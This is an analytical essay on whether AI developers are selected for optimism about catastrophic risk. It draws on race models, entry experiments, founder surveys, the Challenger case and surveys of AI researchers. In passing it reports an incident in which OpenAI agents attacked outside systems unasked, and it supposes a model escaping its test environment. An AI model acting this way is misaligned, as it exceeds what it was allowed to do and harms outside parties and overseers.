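A company that sincerely thought the hazard was close to zero would behave like the crazy type in *Racing to Ruin*. Worried developers might therefore keep racing because they suspect one of the others is an optimist, even if none is.

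In the pacing example, a developer that estimated the hazard at 2% a year would rather race, while developers at 10% and 30% would rather pace together. Fudenberg and Koh also find that a company can sometimes pause alone because it can rely on its rival's wish to avoid disaster. It can't rely on that wish if the rival doesn't expect a disaster.

Gan's formulas allow a rough estimate of how much an optimist would matter. Suppose one developer thinks the hazard is a fifth of what the others think, so it puts the chance of catastrophe in a full-speed race at 24% instead of 75%. It would devote the maximum 95% of its computing power to research and finish in 14.6 months. If the others didn't react, the chance of catastrophe would rise only from 75% to about 77%, because everyone was already racing.

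If the other two developers follow the common rule while the optimist carries on at the old 50%, the chance of catastrophe is about 39% instead of 6%. A developer that accepted the 75% figure would also be tempted to break a voluntary rule, but would speed up much less. An optimist therefore does the most damage when the others are willing to slow down.

Sharing research could also make the optimist more powerful. Gan finds that developers would slow to the common-rule pace if they all published every finding immediately, since nobody could get ahead. But if they disagreed about the danger, the most optimistic one would keep advancing the shared frontier until it thought the risk was too high. The others could only respond by contributing nothing.

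### Money, chips and staff

The developer most willing to race isn't always able to. Gan assumes every developer has the same computing power. If the optimist had only a quarter as much as each rival, it would take about 22 months even if it used 95% of it for research, and it would finish four months after them. To keep up, it would need at least 53% as much as each rival. This limit is important in AI because a few players hold most of the computing infrastructure and talent, as *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* points out.

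Staff can also restrain a careless employer by working elsewhere. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says that many recruits chose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that rivals became much more interested in the practice after a few recruits told them this was the reason.

Investors are a less reliable check, because a founder who expects enormous profits and little danger is easier to fund than one who expects to pause. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic was promoting a $30 trillion market ahead of its share sale while warning about the risks. If capital flows to the most confident companies, the need for capital could strengthen the selection of optimists instead of limiting it.

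### Two experiments with simplified races

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people played a repeated race. In each round, a player chose safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a larger immediate payoff. Races lasted nine rounds on average, and whoever was ahead at the end won a prize of 100. But the winner could lose everything, with a probability that rose with their share of unsafe choices, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%.

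At a maximum of 60%, two players who always chose safe would average 59 each, and two who always chose unsafe would average 27. A player who always chose safe against an unsafe rival would get about 5. The best strategy therefore depends on whether a player trusts the other to choose safe, much as in the second row of the table.

The researchers expected people to play more safely at 90% than at 60%, and their general attitude to risk to predict their choices. The results supported neither prediction. Many players chose the unsafe option even at 90%.

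In exploratory analyses of 338 participants, the most reliable predictor of unsafe play was the rival's last move. When the players were level, seeing the rival play unsafe multiplied a participant's odds of doing the same by about 1.8. The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being ahead reduced unsafe play in one of the two fullest models (*p* = 0.048), but the effect wasn't statistically significant in the other (*p* = 0.113). Participants who started by playing unsafe also tended to continue.

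These results fit the idea that one bold player can lead a cautious one to act more boldly. They can't show whether the bold player acted out of optimism, because the experimenters told everyone the risk. A reckless winner also risked only their own payoff, not their rival's.

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026) gave the game to seven language models in *Humans Are More Diverse* and added versions with three to five players. They first tested whether the models understood the game, using 41 questions about the rules, the state of the race and the payoffs. Some models that recalled the rules well were poor at tracking the race or calculating expected payoffs. Supplying the correct arithmetic, or just changing the answer labels, could change what they did later.

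The models had no common strategy. Two models with similar overall rates of unsafe play could react quite differently to a rival's moves, and adding players didn't consistently make races safer or more dangerous. The experiment is mainly a reason not to use language models as stand-ins for the people who run AI companies.

### The developers' offers to slow down

At Davos in January 2026, an interviewer asked Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. "I think so," he said, as Fudenberg and Koh recount. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world, but said such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

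In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) called for slower progress in AI capabilities because AI had begun to speed up its own development and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems without being asked to. He proposed that every frontier developer give outside evaluators the same access as employees, that developers in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek a wider agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first proposal on its own and left the other two to coordination. Fudenberg and Koh report that Altman, Hassabis and Musk soon voiced support.

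The White House Accord came later that month. Basu summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." It sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so in Gan's model it doesn't slow the race. Even if its audits led every developer to raise safety research from 5% to 25% of computing power, the developers would race harder in response, and the chance of catastrophe would fall only from 75% to 54%.

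More specific proposals followed in November. Amodei outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, though he called a complete pause infeasible and undesirable. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed industry-wide limits based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text.

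On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published *People must remain in control of the future*, which calls for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*, reports that developers would have to prove their safeguards work before crossing each new threshold. If the thresholds were based on perplexity, as Pachocki suggested, a developer might stay below them while making its models more capable in ways that perplexity doesn't capture.

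An offer to stop together is good evidence of worry only if the developer expects to do well out of a race. In the last two rows of the table, even the 2% developer would accept a binding agreement that nobody builds, because it would keep 100, whereas it expects 0.98 × 95, or about 93, if everyone builds. Most of that difference arises because racing would leave it with 95 instead of 100 even if nothing went wrong. If building together left each developer at 110 instead of 95, the 2% developer would turn the agreement down and the other two would still accept it.

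A leading developer might also want a limit that preserves its lead. Karpf makes this point about Anthropic, which he thinks is winning. He argues that the industry shouldn't be trusted to regulate itself, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

A developer's refusal to stop unilaterally also doesn't show that it is relaxed about the danger, since the 30% developer builds in both of those rows. A sacrifice that doesn't depend on what rivals do would be a better test of belief. Amodei says that Anthropic has often given up revenue or much of its commercial lead for the sake of its mission, which would count as such a sacrifice if outsiders could confirm how much it gave up and why. Letting in evaluators is a real commitment, but a developer gives up far less by doing that than by slowing down.

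Still, if the offers are sincere, they count against the simplest version of the optimist theory, in which the leading developers see no danger and would race whatever anyone else did. Amodei's reaction to the OpenAI incident partly fits both explanations. The incident changed his public view of how fast AI should advance, as we would expect if beliefs matter. But he asked for coordination instead of stopping, which is what we would expect from a developer caught in a race. Tan argues that smaller disasters won't slow a race, because the prize for winning remains.

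A developer can also support a slower pace while being optimistic about how much slowing is enough. Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster and thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. He says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely. In his September essay, he wrote that even an extra year or two, spent well, could greatly reduce the risk. In Gan's illustrative model, the best common rule that adds no more than a year still leaves a 47% chance of catastrophe. Two developers could sign the same agreement to slow down and still disagree about whether it had made the next model safe enough to build.

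## Overconfidence and excess entry in other industries

Whether optimists select themselves into risky ventures is easier to test in ordinary business than in AI, because thousands of people start firms every year and researchers can compare their expectations with their results. Collins's *Overconfidence* cites a study of American manufacturing in which over 60% of new entrants had left within five years and almost 80% within ten. But a high failure rate doesn't by itself show that the founders overrated their chances.

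### An entry game

Camerer and Lovallo (1999), in *Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, tried to isolate overconfidence in the laboratory. Groups of 12 to 16 people started with $10 each and decided in every round whether to enter a market with room for two, four, six or eight firms. The experimenters ranked the entrants. Those ranked within the market's capacity shared $50, with higher ranks earning more, and the rest lost their $10. With room for two firms, for example, first place earned $33 and second place $17. Anyone who stayed out kept their $10.

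Each person played 12 rounds ranked by chance and 12 ranked by skill. In most sessions the test of skill was a quiz on sports and current events. Participants learned their rank only after making all their decisions, so they had to bet on how good they thought they were.

Camerer and Lovallo also varied the invitation to participate. In half of the eight sessions, participants knew before signing up that their skill would affect their pay, which gave people who thought they were good at trivia more reason to come.

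As a group, entrants win $50 in prizes and lose $10 for each entrant beyond the market's capacity, so they break even with five excess entrants. People who only wanted to maximize their expected winnings should stop entering at about that point. When people had signed up knowing that skill would count, average profits imply that there were 3.6 excess entrants in the chance rounds and 6.3 in the skill rounds, so the average entrant in the skill rounds lost money.

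The participants also earned a dollar for each correct forecast of how many people would enter, and most of them forecast without bias. They expected many others to enter and thought they would outperform them. Camerer and Lovallo called this "reference group neglect". People who had volunteered because they were good at trivia didn't allow for the others having volunteered for the same reason. A founder who is the best engineer they know could make the same mistake when joining an industry full of people who also stood out among their peers.

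Danková and Servátka (2019), in *Gender Robustness of Overconfidence and Excess Entry*, repeated the experiment in New Zealand with 59 men and 59 women. Six of the original experiment's eight sessions had included only men. The table compares the group's average profit per round in the two experiments, in each country's dollars.

| Experiment and invitation | Chance decides | Skill decides | Extra entrants when skill decides |
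|---|---|---|---|
| Camerer and Lovallo, general | 19.79 | 10.83 | 0.9 |
| Camerer and Lovallo, skill mentioned | 13.96 | −13.13 | 2.7 |
| Danková and Servátka, general | 25.21 | 23.75 | 0.1 |
| Danková and Servátka, skill mentioned | 33.33 | 28.54 | 0.5 |

The replication found differences in the same direction, but they were much smaller and not statistically significant. Women who came to the sessions that advertised skill entered less often than other women, which was sensible because they did worse than the men on the sports quiz. A second experiment used sums instead of trivia and also found no effect of skill or self-selection on entry.

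Other entry games give mixed results. According to Live Science's *Overconfidence Ensures Failure in Business*, a team led by Briony Pulford had participants decide whether to open restaurants and found that overconfidence caused excess entry when success depended on skill. Grieco and Hogarth attribute excess entry in their experiment to a liking for uncertain bets in areas where people feel competent, rather than to overconfidence itself, though they also observed reference group neglect.

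Collins describes work by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered an industry only when it looked easy. People who find a task easy tend to forget that their competitors do too. When a task is hard, they forget that their competitors also find it hard, so too few enter.

This offers only limited reassurance about AI. Making a very powerful system safe is hard, and people can rank themselves too low at a hard task while still overestimating how well they will do at it. Founders care about their rank when deciding whether to compete, but the rest of the world needs the system to be safe, and outranking other developers doesn't help if they all fail.

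### What founders say about their chances

Surveys of founders have found more extreme numbers than laboratory experiments. Cooper, Woo and Dunkelberg (1988), in *Entrepreneurs' Perceived Chances for Success*, asked 2,994 Americans who had recently become business owners about their odds of success. On average, they gave themselves 8.1 chances in 10, and a third gave themselves 10 out of 10. They gave "any business like yours" an average of only 5.9. About 68% thought their own odds were better than those of similar businesses, and 5% thought they were worse.

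Owners with little education, experience or capital were about as confident as those who were well prepared. All the background factors together explained only 1% of the variation in the odds that owners gave themselves.

It is less clear how wrong they were. Cooper and colleagues expected owners to give themselves no more than an even chance of success, because studies suggested that fewer than half of businesses last five years under the same owner. But an owner who sells or retires hasn't necessarily failed. Hogarth and Karelaia cite a later estimate in *Entrepreneurial Success and Failure* that half of firms close within four years, but only about a third of all firms close as failures. By that standard, the typical owner overestimated their chances by about 14 percentage points, rather than 30 or more.

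Most people can also rationally think they are better than average, as Benoît and Dubra showed in *Apparent Overconfidence* (2011). Suppose that half of all drivers never crash, the other half have a 40% chance of crashing each year, and nobody knows which half they are in. After a year, 80% of drivers haven't crashed, and each of them should put the chance of being a safe driver at 62.5%. So 80% of drivers can rationally think they are probably in the safer half.

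The average belief still has to match reality. It does in this example, because 80% of 62.5% is 50%. The business owners' average of 81% was too high if only about two-thirds of them succeeded, but the survey didn't define success or set a deadline for it.

Hogarth and Karelaia raise a further problem with surveying people who have already started a business. In their model, potential founders judge their skill correctly on average, but those who overrate themselves are more likely to enter, as with the winner's curse.

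In one simulation, only the top 16% of people have enough skill to succeed. Even when people's estimates of their own skill have a 0.9 correlation with their true skill, 8% of entrants fail, and about 10% of those who stay out would have succeeded. When the correlation is 0.5 and the whole population underrates itself by 0.9 standard deviations, 22% of entrants still fail, and most entrants have overrated their skill.

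So a survey of founders would find overconfidence even in a population of modest people. Hogarth and Karelaia argue that Camerer and Lovallo's comparison between chance and skill has a similar weakness, because it can be rational to enter more often when you know something about your chances than when the ranking is random. The objection is fair, but it doesn't explain the losses in the self-selected sessions, since players who understood their chances would have stopped entering before the average entrant lost money.

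### Optimism before and after starting a business

To find out whether founders were already optimists, researchers have to measure their optimism before they become founders. The British Household Panel Survey makes this possible because, every year from 1991, interviewers asked the same people whether they expected to be better off financially in a year's time and, a year later, whether they were.

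*Entrepreneurship* (Dawson, de Meza and colleagues, 2014) compared employees who later became self-employed with employees who never did. Among people with the same prospects and background, the future self-employed were about 10% more likely to forecast an improvement. Once people were established in self-employment, the gap was about 38%.

The first figure is evidence of selection, because these people were still in ordinary jobs. The increase to 38% looks like an effect of self-employment itself. Optimism also fell when people left self-employment, and those who had gone back to a job were about as optimistic as the future self-employed. Some of the increase could be selection, since the group with the 38% gap had been self-employed for more than a year, and the most optimistic may be the slowest to give up.

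Measuring optimism by whether people earn less than they forecast can mislead, as Dawson and colleagues illustrate with two types of worker. One type earns 100 in a job and the other earns 50, while both would earn 60 working for themselves. Nobody knows their type at first, so everyone takes a job and expects to earn the average, 75. The less productive workers then earn 50 and quit to work for themselves. In the data, these future founders would look like optimists because they overestimated their income, even though everyone behaved rationally.

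That alone would explain worse results among the future self-employed than among other employees, but not their significantly higher expectations.

de Meza, Dawson and colleagues (2019), in *Curb Your Enthusiasm*, used the same survey to see what happened to the optimists. They compared 618 employees who later became self-employed business owners with 7,367 who didn't. The future owners were more optimistic beforehand by an eighth of a standard deviation, which is a small difference. An employee one standard deviation more optimistic than another was 1.3 percentage points more likely to start a business, in a sample where 7.6% did.

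The relationship with earnings was much stronger. Among the self-employed, those with below-average optimism earned 32% more than those with above-average optimism, after allowing for what they had earned as employees. A one standard deviation increase in optimism was associated with earnings £283 a month lower for business owners and £48 a month higher for people who stayed in jobs. De Meza and colleagues conclude that optimists start businesses that a realist would not have started. Optimists may also run their businesses worse, which would produce the same pattern.

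This is the best evidence here that optimists select themselves into risky ventures, and it suggests that the selection is weak and the experience of running a business matters more. But about one employee in 13 in that sample started a business, whereas only a handful of people run frontier AI developers. Selection could be much stronger when so few people are selected. Even a difference of an eighth of a standard deviation would raise the chance that someone goes ahead from 58% to 65% in the earlier example of five actors who could each start a project worth −1.

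### Other reasons to take a bad bet

Many people would start a business even with a perfectly accurate forecast. According to de Meza and colleagues, new owners most often say they want autonomy, and someone who hates having a boss may happily accept a lower income. *Seeking the Roots of Entrepreneurship*, a research review, observes that standard theories of risk and return don't fully explain why people start businesses and persist with them despite low returns for the risk.

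A small chance of an enormous prize attracts people too. In *The Return to Independent Invention*, Åstebro (2003) examined 1,091 inventions, 75 of which reached the market. Of those 75, six returned more than 1,400% and 60% lost money. In *Skewness Seeking*, a laboratory study, Åstebro, Mata and Santos-Pinto (2015) found that both students and executives took more risk when a lottery offered a rare large win. AI companies offer founders and investors the same kind of bet, so someone can be willing to invest in one without holding an unusual belief about the odds.

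Big prizes don't explain all of the inventors' behavior. In *Inventor Perseverance after Being Told to Quit*, Åstebro, Jeffrey and Adomdza (2007) surveyed inventors who had received expert advice to stop, which the researchers call highly diagnostic. The sample was 780 Canadians, according to The Long and Short's *Ideas Aren't Everything*. After the advice, 29% kept spending money and 51% kept spending time. Optimists spent 166% more than pessimists. Those who had already spent $10,000 typically spent another $10,000, which suggests that people also found it hard to abandon an earlier investment.

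Regulators should worry about inventors who reject good advice, because a warning alone may do little to change an optimist's behavior. But most of the inventors did stop spending money.

Society might even benefit when some people ignore the advice. Most of Åstebro's 1,091 inventions never reached the market, but an investor who had backed all of them would have earned an average pretax return of 11.4%, not counting any gains to customers. Hogarth and Karelaia aren't convinced that this makes overconfidence socially useful. In their model, greater confidence leads to fewer missed opportunities but more failures, while better judgment reduces both.

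Whoever is right about ordinary business, the argument doesn't carry over to catastrophic risk. When a restaurant fails, the owner loses their savings, but the customers benefited from low prices while it was open. With AI, the founders may get rich while everyone else takes most of the risk.

### Optimism about profit and optimism about harm

All these studies concern people's optimism about their own money or abilities. The argument about AI developers depends on optimism about harm to others, and someone could easily overestimate their company's profits while judging its dangers realistically.

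Some evidence suggests that optimism is a general trait. De Meza and colleagues found that financial optimists were more likely to get divorced and to smoke heavily. They also cite a Swedish study in which self-employed people were more optimistic than employees about the national economy, which neither group controlled. But smokers who underestimate the danger of cigarettes are mostly misjudging a risk to themselves. None of this evidence shows that financial optimists underestimate the harm they might do to strangers.

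How much this matters depends on the correlation between optimism about AI profits and optimism about safety. Suppose the correlation is 0.3, and people who found AI companies are two standard deviations more optimistic about profits than average. They will then be 0.6 standard deviations more optimistic about safety on average. In the example of five actors and a project worth −1, the chance that someone goes ahead rises from 58% to 88%, provided the actors' errors still vary as much as before.

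The correlation could also be negative. A person who expects AI to transform the economy has reason to expect both large profits and large dangers, while a person who thinks it is overhyped expects neither. Anthropic promoted a $30 trillion market while warning of catastrophe, and the two beliefs are consistent. With a correlation of −0.3, the same founders would be more worried than average, and the chance that someone goes ahead would fall to 25%. We can't tell from the research on entrepreneurs which of these figures is closer to the truth.

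The Space Shuttle is a closer case, because the people running it were estimating a danger to other people's lives. The physicist Richard Feynman served on the commission that investigated the breakup of the shuttle *Challenger*, which killed its crew of seven in January 1986. In *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), his appendix to the commission's report, he wrote that estimates of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew ranged from about 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000. Working engineers gave the higher figures, and management gave the very low ones.

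The range safety officer, whose job was to protect people on the ground, had studied nearly 2,900 earlier rocket flights and found that about 1 in 25 had failed. He thought better technology and special care might bring the risk a little below 1 in 100, but probably not to 1 in 1,000.

The shuttle eventually flew 135 missions and lost two, or about 1 in 68. If management's figure had been right, the chance of losing two or more would have been about one in a million.

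NASA's managers put the risk of a hazardous technology lower than people with less reason to defend it did. This counts against the idea that those in charge worry less because they know more, since the engineers who knew the hardware best were among the more worried. But it doesn't show that NASA promoted optimists. Feynman suggested that managers might have wanted to reassure the government to keep their funding, or might have sincerely believed their figure because they communicated so badly with their own engineers. The first would be a problem of incentives, and the second a real difference in belief.

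One disaster can't show how common such gaps are, either. Commissions investigate accidents, so we hear much less about technologies whose managers were confident and right.

Feynman particularly objected to NASA treating earlier flights with damaged seals as evidence that the damage was safe. Before *Challenger*'s last flight, the shuttle had flown 24 times without losing a crew. If the risk on each flight was 1 in 100, the chance of that was 79%, so the record was almost no help in deciding whether the engineers or the managers were right.

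## What AI developers believe about catastrophic risk

A large survey found almost no difference between how researchers in industry and at universities answered the same questions, though it didn't single out frontier developers. If AI companies were like NASA before *Challenger*, the people building frontier models would think the models safer than equally qualified people elsewhere do.

### Researchers in industry and at universities

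In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues report on an October 2023 survey of people who had recently published at one of six leading AI venues. They invited about 20,000 people, and 2,778 replied, a response rate of 15%. The invitation offered $50 and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to avoid attracting a disproportionate number of people who worry about AI. Each respondent received one of three questions about extinction, chosen at random.

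| What is the chance of this? | Median answer | Share answering at least 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI advances cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 47% |
| The same outcome, because people can't control advanced AI | 10% | 51% |
| The same outcome as in the first question, within 100 years | 5% | 41% |

The second result is odd because losing control of AI is only one way that AI could cause extinction, so it can't be more likely than all the ways combined. These numbers are clearly rough, and the wording of a question can matter much more than it did here. Grace and colleagues cite another survey in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by nearly six orders of magnitude depending on how the researchers asked. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the lower answers came from people who had first seen examples of rare events,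 such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning.

Researchers in industry and academia both gave a median 5% chance of extinction. When asked about the overall effect of AI that outperforms people at every task, industry researchers gave extremely good outcomes a median probability of 12.75%, compared with 10% for academics. Both groups gave extremely bad outcomes a median of 5%.

This is only modest evidence against the idea that builders are unusually optimistic about safety, because "industry" covers anyone at a company who publishes AI research, including many people who have never worked on a frontier model. Industry researchers were also only 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, so the survey could have missed the least worried ones.

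The median can also hide real differences between groups. From the 2022 survey to the 2023 survey, the average probability respondents gave to an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the median stayed at 5%.

The 5% figure is probably not due to worried people being more likely to respond. AI Impacts, the research group behind the survey, found the same median among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. The median was 9% among those who had thought about them a lot. Thinking about the subject may make people more worried, or worried people may think about it more.

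The survey is now three years old. AI Impacts ran another in 2024 but hadn't published the results by October 2025. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares the answers of 241 language models with those of human researchers, but its human figures are still from 2023.

### Smaller groups of experts

For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people with machine learning experience and received 111 responses. The respondents' opinions formed two clusters. People in one cluster saw AI as a controllable tool that would have no goals of its own and could always be switched off by its owners. People in the other saw it as an uncontrollable agent that would develop a drive to preserve itself.

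Industry professionals averaged 3.57 on a five-point scale when asked whether people overstate catastrophic risks, compared with 3.27 for academics and 1.57 for safety researchers. Selection of optimists would predict a higher average in industry than in academia. But the published averages are consistent with an industry group of only 14 people, and the gap of 0.30 has a standard error of about 0.36, so it could easily be chance. The industry group was also less inclined than the academics to think that safety work wastes time.

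Field found that about 63% of the experts knew little or nothing about instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. People who knew the term were less likely to call the risks overstated. Unfamiliarity with safety research may explain some of the skepticism, as Field suggests, but the correlation is weak (−0.23), and people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it. Reading a short passage on AI risk didn't clearly change people's opinions.

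In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 55% of AI researchers said that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. But a developer can be an expert at building models and still be new to the arguments about their dangers, because these are different kinds of expertise.

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study from late 2025, in which experts answered anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revised their answers. The 272 participants came from industry, academia, government and civil society in 37 countries, according to MIT Sloan (2026). On average, they gave 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years if governments and companies carried on as usual. The average estimate was 21.5% for AI with dangerous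 capabilities and 16.6% for competition between developers. Participants still put five of the risks above 10% when they assumed practical precautions were in place.

These figures are much higher than the 5% in the larger survey, but they describe a milder event. A million deaths or $100 billion in losses was enough to count as a catastrophe, and some natural disasters have cost more than $100 billion. The figures are also averages, which a few very high answers can pull up. In the 2023 survey, the average answer to the general extinction question was 16.2%, more than three times the median.

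The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) defined an AI catastrophe much more strictly, as one that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. The table gives the median expert's estimates from May and June 2026.

| Progress in AI up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

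The same experts were more worried than the public about smaller disasters. Their median estimate of the chance that an AI event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 was 62%, compared with 35% for the general public. People who understand AI are therefore not always less worried about it than people who don't. But both studies combine people from AI companies with other experts, so they can't show whether developers are less worried than those other experts.

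Results can also depend heavily on who chooses to answer. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked an audience at Harvard that had come to hear about the subject nearly the same extinction question. Before the event, the median answer was around 50%, ten times the figure for AI researchers.

### Expecting AI soon is different from expecting it to be safe

AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that AI experts are selected for optimism, because people who expect rapid progress are more likely to enter the field and those who expect human-level AI soon are more likely to try to build it. In a collection of older predictions, researchers working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities, expected it about two decades earlier than other AI researchers did. AI researchers also seemed to expect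 it earlier than most outsiders.

In that analysis, "optimistic" means expecting AI to arrive early, not expecting it to be safe. The two are easy to confuse when others summarize the point, as in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), which warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers "optimistic about the field's potential". AI Impacts also concedes that the experts may expect AI sooner because they know more about it.

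If anything, this kind of selection could make developers more worried. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, and everyone accepted the Forecasting Research Institute's figures for 2100, someone who gave rapid progress a 20% chance should put the risk of catastrophe at 3.6%, while someone who gave it an 80% chance should put it at 8.4%. Developers who expect rapid progress would then put the risk more than twice as high as critics who expect slow progress, unless the developers also had more faith in their safeguards.

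There is some evidence that AI developers see serious risks in AI. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers from universities and frontier developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. The academics were more skeptical than the frontier researchers that this automation would lead to explosive growth. Twenty-five interviews are too few to show what frontier staff think in general, but the results are hard to reconcile with the view that developers see nothing to fear.

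### What the companies' leaders say

Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance of a civilization-scale catastrophe is well above the median researcher's 5%, though close to the survey's average of 16.2%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists a similar figure of 10–30% for Musk, and one below 0.01% for LeCun, who worked at Meta but didn't run it. The list gives no dates and includes a caveat that people mean different things by "doom", so small differences between the figures matter little.

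LeCun's figure is at least a thousand times lower than the other two, too large a difference to attribute to definitions. Koçak and colleagues set out some of his reasoning. He expects AI to develop gradually, with countermeasures appearing alongside each new threat. For example, he expects people's own AI assistants to block hostile AIs' attempts to manipulate them, as a spam filter blocks spam. He also expects breakthroughs to spread too quickly for anyone to gain a lasting advantage.

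The list has no figures for Altman, Hassabis or Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. This is a serious gap because the unilateralist's curse depends on the most optimistic person able to act. Knowing that two leaders are worried doesn't help much if a third thinks the danger is negligible and hasn't said so.

Still, the figures from Amodei and Musk count against the simple theory that people build AI because they think it is safe. Under the usual standards for dams, aircraft and medicines, a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years would be intolerable. Amodei's figure is not limited to five years, but few industries would accept a 10% chance of destroying civilization over any period.

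### Why someone might build at those odds

A leader can be pessimistic about AI but optimistic about their own company. Interview and survey questions are usually about the risk from AI built by anyone, whereas a leader deciding whether to build needs to know how much their own company changes that risk. Suppose a founder and a critic both think the chance of catastrophe is 20% without the company, but the founder thinks the company lowers it to 18% and the critic thinks it raises it to 22%. Asked for their probability of doom, they would answer 18% and 22%, and both would sound worried even though they disagree about whether the company should exist.

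Selection could favor people who are optimistic about their own effect on AI risk. Among people equally worried about AI, only those who think they would make it safer would found companies. A survey that measures only estimates of total risk would miss this difference.

Musk's reason for taking part is slightly different. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, he has indicated that he believes superintelligence would happen even without him. If he's right, his estimate of the total risk hardly affects his decision, as with the worried developers in the race models.

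A leader might also think the expected benefits are large enough to justify the risk. By the break-even formula, an altruist who accepts a 10% risk must think success is worth at least a ninth of what a catastrophe would destroy, or at least a third if the risk is 25%. People who think AI will cure most diseases may well expect benefits that large, though that is a lot to expect from any technology. Many researchers are also both hopeful and worried. In the survey by Grace and colleagues, 68% thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones, and nearly half of those optimists still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

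Finally, leaders may not believe the risk estimates they give in public. A leader can say "25%" in an interview without penalty and without committing to do anything. A high estimate can even help the company by making its product sound powerful and its chief executive sound candid. A leader who said 25% but privately believed 1% would fit the theory that AI developers are selected for optimism, while appearing to refute it. But leaders can also have reasons to understate the danger, such as avoiding regulation, so their private estimates could also be higher than their public ones.

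Public statements are therefore evidence against the idea that every developer thinks AI is safe. Developers could still differ from others in how much they think each company adds to the danger. This narrower difference seems more plausible, but none of the surveys described here measures it.

### How to find out

Even if a one-time survey found that staff at frontier AI developers were less worried about catastrophic risk than similar researchers elsewhere, it couldn't show whether the cause was selection, the job itself or inside knowledge, because all three would produce the same answers.

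A survey that finds no difference is just as hard to interpret. People who join an AI developer might start with a 2% estimate of catastrophic risk and rise to 5% after seeing a model escape its test environment, while outsiders stay at 5%. The equal medians for industry and academia could hide a similar pattern.

A better study would have an independent body ask everyone who receives a job offer from a frontier developer to estimate catastrophic risk before they accept or decline. If those who accept give lower estimates than those who decline, the difference is a selection effect. Asking both groups again a year later would show whether the job changed anyone's estimate. The study would have to keep following people who quit, because otherwise the departure of worried employees would look like employees becoming less worried.

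A study of job offers would miss some of the selection, since someone who expects AI to kill everyone may never apply. To include those people, researchers could follow a group of graduate students for several years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes monthly surveys of AI scientists, industry leaders and other experts. These surveys might also help if participants reported whenever they joined an AI company or turned down an offer from one.

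Amodei's proposal to give outside evaluators the same access as employees would help show how far employees' beliefs about risk reflect motivated reasoning rather than knowledge, because the evaluators would see the same evidence without working for the developer. Evaluators may be unusually worried to begin with, so the useful comparison is between their risk estimates before and after they get access.

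The questions would have to cover the total risk, the company's next model, and that model's effect on the total. The study might also have to be large. If the people who join differ from those who decline by only an eighth of a standard deviation, like the future business owners in the British survey, the study would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. For a difference of half a standard deviation, about 63 in each group would be enough.

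Even a study of that size would mostly describe employees. The beliefs of the heads of frontier developers matter most, but there are too few of these leaders for statistics to be much use. The best substitute is probably a dated record of what each leader said about the danger before they had a company to defend.

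## Founders who build AI because they think they are safer than rivals

On May 25, 2015, about half a year before OpenAI launched, Sam Altman emailed Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI. Since it would happen anyway, he thought it would be good "for someone other than Google to do it first". The email became public through Musk's lawsuit against Altman, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reprints it.

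A founder can reason this way without believing that AI is safe, as long as they believe that somebody will build it and that they would do a better job.

### Three founding stories

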